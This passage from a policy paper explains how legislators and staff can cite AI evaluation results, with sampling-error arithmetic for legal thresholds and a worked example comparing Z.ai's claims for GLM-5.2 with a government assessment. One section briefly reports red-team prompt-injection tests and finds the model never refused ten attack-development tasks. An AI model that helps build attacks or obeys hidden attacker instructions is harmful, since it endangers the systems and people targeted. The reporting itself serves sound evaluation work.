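A developer could stay below a legal threshold by choosing weak test settings, so the regulator has to specify the settings and should not rely on the company's own run. A procedure for replacing tests lets the regulator retire a faulty one without waiting for a new law.

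For a sanction, sampling error can decide whether a company is on the wrong side of the line. Suppose a law applies to models that would solve more than 80% of a large pool of software tasks, and the regulator tests each model on 500 of them. A model that would solve 79% of the whole pool falls outside the law. By the formula given earlier, its standard error is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or about 1.8 points, so it would score above 80% on the test more than a quarter of the time. To penalise such a model by mistake no more than once in 100 tests, the regulator would have to act only on scores above roughly:

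79 + 2.33 × 1.8 = 83.2%

With this protection, the law would miss some models that do exceed 80%. The legislature could avoid this by defining the threshold as the score on those exact 500 tasks. The result would then no longer depend on which tasks were chosen by chance, though the score could still vary between runs. But the law would depend on a fixed set of questions, and developers would have a strong reason to obtain them.

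### A worked example: GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a good example for anyone writing about a developer's claims. In each section, CAISI puts the developer's reported results and its own in the same table. An appendix gives the scores, their standard errors and most of the settings.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, with "capability roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models used similar numbers of tokens. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but judged its overall capabilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software test.

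A careless brief might report the developer's claim like this:

> The Chinese model GLM-5.2 now performs between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

This sentence turns Z.ai's claim into a fact. It also extends a claim about coding to everything the model does, and drops both "roughly" and the condition about tokens. For a bill finding or a detailed brief, the standard would allow something closer to this:

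Z.ai, which released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, reports that the model's coding ability is roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 at similar token use. On PortBench, a private software test, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points) in July 2026, compared with 60.7% (standard error 4.0 points) for Opus 4.8.

The remaining details would go in a footnote. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers at maximum reasoning effort, in a general-purpose scaffold, with a budget of one million weighted tokens per task. It used a compressed version of the model, which seems to be the one Z.ai offers to customers. CAISI's report does not give PortBench's version number or the number of runs, and outsiders cannot repeat the test because the tasks are private.

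The uncertainty matters here because both standard errors are large. The difference between the two PortBench scores is 19.0 points, and its standard error is:

√(4.5² + 4.0²) = 6.0 points

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 7 to 31 points. The brief can safely state that GLM-5.2 did worse than Opus 4.8 on this test, but not that it did exactly 19 points worse. CAISI's table omits Opus 4.6's PortBench score, but CAISI's May evaluation put that model at 60%. The two Claude models scored about the same on this test, and GLM-5.2 scored well below both.

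These results don't show that Z.ai misreported anything. Its claim was about standard coding benchmarks, whereas PortBench is private and tests a particular kind of programming. The Z.ai scores that CAISI reproduced were for science and mathematics, not for the coding tests behind the claim. On the public SWE-bench Verified, CAISI measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Opus 4.8. That result counts against Z.ai's ranking, although GLM-5.2 might have scored higher with a scaffold built for it.

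CAISI also recorded what Z.ai left out. The company reported no benchmark results for hacking, for agent security (how well a model resists hidden instructions from an attacker) or for safeguards. A reader might assume that Z.ai was hiding bad news, but CAISI's own results were mixed:

- In hacking, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On a test of building attacks on the software behind the Chrome browser, it scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8.
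- In agent security, none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded in taking control of the model. When CAISI developed new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones.
- On safeguards, it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but never refused to continue on ten tasks that involved developing an attack. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models.

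The agent security results would have been good advertising for Z.ai, but the company may not have run such tests. A policymaker should therefore write "Z.ai reported no results" without guessing why.

A citation needs a date of access, even when the source is a careful official document. CAISI's report is dated 8 July 2026 but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. Either CAISI revised the text after 8 July or one of the dates is wrong. An official who records when they read the document and keeps a copy can later show which version they used.

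Most of this detail would distract listeners in a speech. A background remark can meet the standard in one sentence that gives the tester, the date, the model and a limited claim, such as "In July 2026 the US government's testers judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, an American model from the previous December."

### Who has the time?

Congressional staff have too little time before a hearing to investigate every score in the testimony, so a committee could list the eight items in its letter of invitation and ask witnesses to provide them for any result they quote. Meserole's testimony relied on about seven results, which would have meant about 56 short entries. Witnesses who understand the evidence should already know most of this information, and they could write "not stated" for anything they don't know.

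Tools such as Evaluation Cards could reduce the work further. One of the policy specialists its creators interviewed called the time saved "huge", but the researchers have yet to carry out their planned systematic study of how well the site works for its users. The site also helps only with results it has collected, and a hearing may depend on a figure that a company published the week before.

Staff who have time for only one question should usually ask what the test required the model to do. The answer often shows at once that a claim is too broad. For example, GPQA is a multiple-choice exam, so staff should not cite a GPQA score as proof that a model can run a laboratory.

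### What if the settings are secret?

Developers may object that their prompts and scaffolds are trade secrets, or that details of a test could help someone build a weapon. Both concerns can be legitimate, but they apply to only part of the standard. A company reveals little sensitive information by stating the model version, the number of attempts, the date or the standard error. It can also describe a scaffold in general terms without publishing the code, for example as its own coding product with internet access turned off.

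When details are dangerous to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that the developer share them with an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its system card. Reed and colleagues add that a company can black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and still show readers what kind of task it is. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or use the very different ability to plan a series of steps.

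A third party's statement shows that someone outside the company has seen the details, but the public still has to trust that person's judgement. Readers of METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic were in a similar position. Such a result can support a finding in a bill if the citation mentions the redactions. A legal threshold or a sanction needs more disclosure, because the company subject to the rule and any court that reviews it must be able to examine how the regulator reached its number.

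### Would strict rules favour delay?

A demand for better evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing, and waiting for independent proof has drawbacks. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that their framework "is not about slowing down AI development" and argue that trustworthy evaluations would let people adopt useful AI sooner, but they offer no evidence for this prediction. Their proposal that developers justify their tests before deploying AI in areas such as healthcare could delay some products, at least at first.

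The citation standard is less likely to cause delay because its lower levels require disclosure rather than proof. Legislators can cite a developer's warning the day it appears if they state that it comes from the developer and that nobody has checked it. Independent testing is essential only when a law uses a score to impose a duty or a penalty.

If a developer reports that an unreleased model can help design a biological weapon, a government may have to restrict the model before anyone outside the company can test it. The government should then say that it is acting on weaker evidence than the standard requires. It could make the restriction temporary and require the company to give an independent tester access before the restriction expires.

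Officials could also abuse the standard by applying it only to numbers they dislike. A member who wants looser rules might demand standard errors for alarming results but repeat a company's safety scores without question, and a member who wants stricter rules might do the reverse. A committee can limit this by setting its requirements before it knows which results witnesses will present and applying them to every witness, including those from government agencies.
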